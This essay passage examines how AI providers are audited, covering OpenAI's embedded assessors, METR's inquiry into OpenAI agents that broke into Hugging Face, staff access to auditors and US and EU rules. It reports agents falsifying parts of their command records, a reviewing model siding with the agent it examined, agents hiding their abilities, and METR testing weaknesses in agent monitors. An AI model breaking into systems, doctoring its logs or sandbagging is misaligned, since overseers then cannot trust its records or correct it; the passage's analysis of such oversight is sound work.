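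In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors and its decision to act voluntarily, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

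None of the four assignments includes checking that customers use the same model the assessors examined. Brundage and colleagues expect this check in any audit above their lowest level. METR's work on monitoring is probably the closest to an integrity audit. In two separate three-week exercises this year, METR staff tried to get past the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and found new weaknesses in both. Someone from the research group Redwood Research joined them for the second exercise.

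Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, warns that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Her objection is strong for the questions these assessors study, but much weaker for integrity, where many questions have definite answers and the methods for checking files are decades old.

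### What the Hugging Face inquiry took

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives some idea of what a serious inquiry costs. It describes how two METR staff and one Redwood researcher investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. They charged no fee but used $400,000 of free computing credits, or at least $22,000 per person for each day on site.

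OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. The investigators' first report questioned how the company had assembled the data, and their second noted that the transcripts were incomplete. After each report, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more material, which shows that auditors can gain a lot by writing down exactly what is missing.

They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI still set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents during training, its own investigation and its planned fixes. It also limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100.

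The agents had successfully falsified parts of their command records in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. All the cases they saw were minor, but an auditor would have been wrong to treat the transcripts as a complete and accurate log. In October METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record such transcripts as security-critical infrastructure.

The three investigators could not read that much text, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Hall and Thompson quote the investigators' finding that one of these agents, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the OpenAI models involved in the incident. The investigators admit that their method was not robust against deception by the AI doing the analysis. An auditor who suspects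 a provider should avoid relying on that provider's models.

Even an honest AI reviewer creates extra work. When Hall and Thompson tested AI reviewers at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best ones caught about 80% of cases in which an agent had hidden its abilities. If a reviewer did equally well at spotting falsified transcripts, and 7% of 1,300 were falsified, someone would have to check about 133 flagged transcripts, of which about 73 would be falsified and about 60 would be false alarms.

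METR also acknowledges in the report that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies. The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and this influenced their decisions during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor that refuses a fee therefore still has a reason to be lenient if it needs companies to invite it.

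Working alongside employees may add to the problem. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Gyges points out that METR discloses strong social ties between some of its staff and AI companies' employees. But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, so he doesn't conclude that they should stay away.

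### Employees who talk to auditors

An employee can tell an auditor which database to look at, as Two Sigma's staff could have done. But under OpenAI's terms, if an employee whom the company has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Someone who suspected their manager of altering a model would therefore have to reveal themselves to the company first. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, also complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages.

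Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule protects the company from gossip, and an auditor should want better evidence than one person's word. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

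A dispute that came before these agreements may make employees more cautious. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

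The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can have a legitimate reason to talk to an assessor and still share something company policy forbids. An outsider would need to see the messages and the policy to judge the case. An employee deciding whether to approach an assessor this winter won't have seen them either, so the safest course for that employee is to say nothing. Written rules on what staff may tell an assessor, agreed before the assessment starts, would help both sides. A way for staff to contact the assessor without the employer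 knowing would also help, combined with legal protection like the SEC rule that Two Sigma's separation agreements broke.

### Who could commission an audit

The provider can start an audit immediately, without a new law, and can open every file to the auditor. It may also show an auditor it trusts information that it would fight to keep from a regulator, such as the additional data that OpenAI supplied during the Hugging Face inquiry. This arrangement works well when the suspect is an employee or an outside attacker, but it is the worst one when the suspect is the provider itself, because the provider sets the scope and decides whether to invite the auditor back. The results from Gujarat suggest that this control over the auditor matters a great deal.

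Customers have the clearest motive for catching a switched model, since they are paying for the one named in the contract. They can keep their own requests and replies, and some black-box tests cost them less than a dollar. But customers rarely have the bargaining power to demand the parameters, and each would prefer somebody else to pay. If a deeper audit costs $1 million and is worth $30,000 to each of 100 customers, it is worth $3 million to them together, but none would buy it alone. A trade association could collect the money if the customers know about one another.

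An insurer that covers losses from tampering has a financial reason to want an accurate audit, because it loses money if the audit misses a problem or if a false alarm drives away a sound client. Suppose its policy pays out up to $50 million and has a 2% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. A $300,000 audit that halves this chance saves the insurer $500,000 on average. If the policy pays at most $10 million, the saving drops to $100,000 and the insurer will skip the audit, even though the possible harm is unchanged. Insurers also care only about losses that lead to claims. Many of the Two Sigma funds made money from the altered models and would have had nothing to claim. A provider may also hide problems from an auditor whose findings could raise its premium or void its cover.

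Only a regulator can arrive unannounced, compel a provider to open its files and punish any wrongdoing it finds, so it is the best auditor when the provider is the suspect. But regulators may lack skilled staff, and their priorities change. For example, they have just withdrawn SR 11-7, which some banks had built their model controls around. National regulators also have little power over an anonymous reseller in another country.

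A public fund could pay auditors and assign them at random, as the central pool did in Gujarat. It could also pay for audits that no customer would buy, and for repeat checks on the auditors. But funding alone does not secure access. METR, which comes close to this arrangement, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months and still gets access only on terms the companies agree to. A compulsory levy on providers would give the fund a steadier income, but the providers would lobby over who runs it.

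The most promising arrangement is probably for a regulator to guarantee auditors access and for a fund to choose and pay them. Customers could meanwhile keep running cheap black-box tests, which require no permission. A regulator and a fund would be excessive for a small forecasting firm. It may be enough for the firm to hire an auditor to compare published hashes, because anyone can repeat that check.

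### European and American rules

The EU's AI Act lets providers assess most "high-risk" systems themselves, including models that score people's creditworthiness or rank job applicants. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs, and it names poisoned training data and manipulated inputs among the threats. This rule is aimed mainly at outsiders, and a provider is not an unauthorised third party to its own model. A lender that secretly altered its credit model would also be the one assessing whether the model complied. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but this depends on the provider admitting that it made one.

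These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

In the United States, Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals for the most capable AI models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much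 more like the bank supervisors Amodei had in mind. It would also make developers liable for unintentional harm their models cause to others, which might give insurers a reason to commission audits. Most of its measures would start after 18 months.

Anthropic had circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws.

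Approval before release would protect customers from a later switch to a different model only if someone also recorded the approved model's hash and kept comparing it with the hash of the model in use. These proposals all concern the most advanced AI, so they would not apply to a hedge fund's trading models or an electricity forecast.
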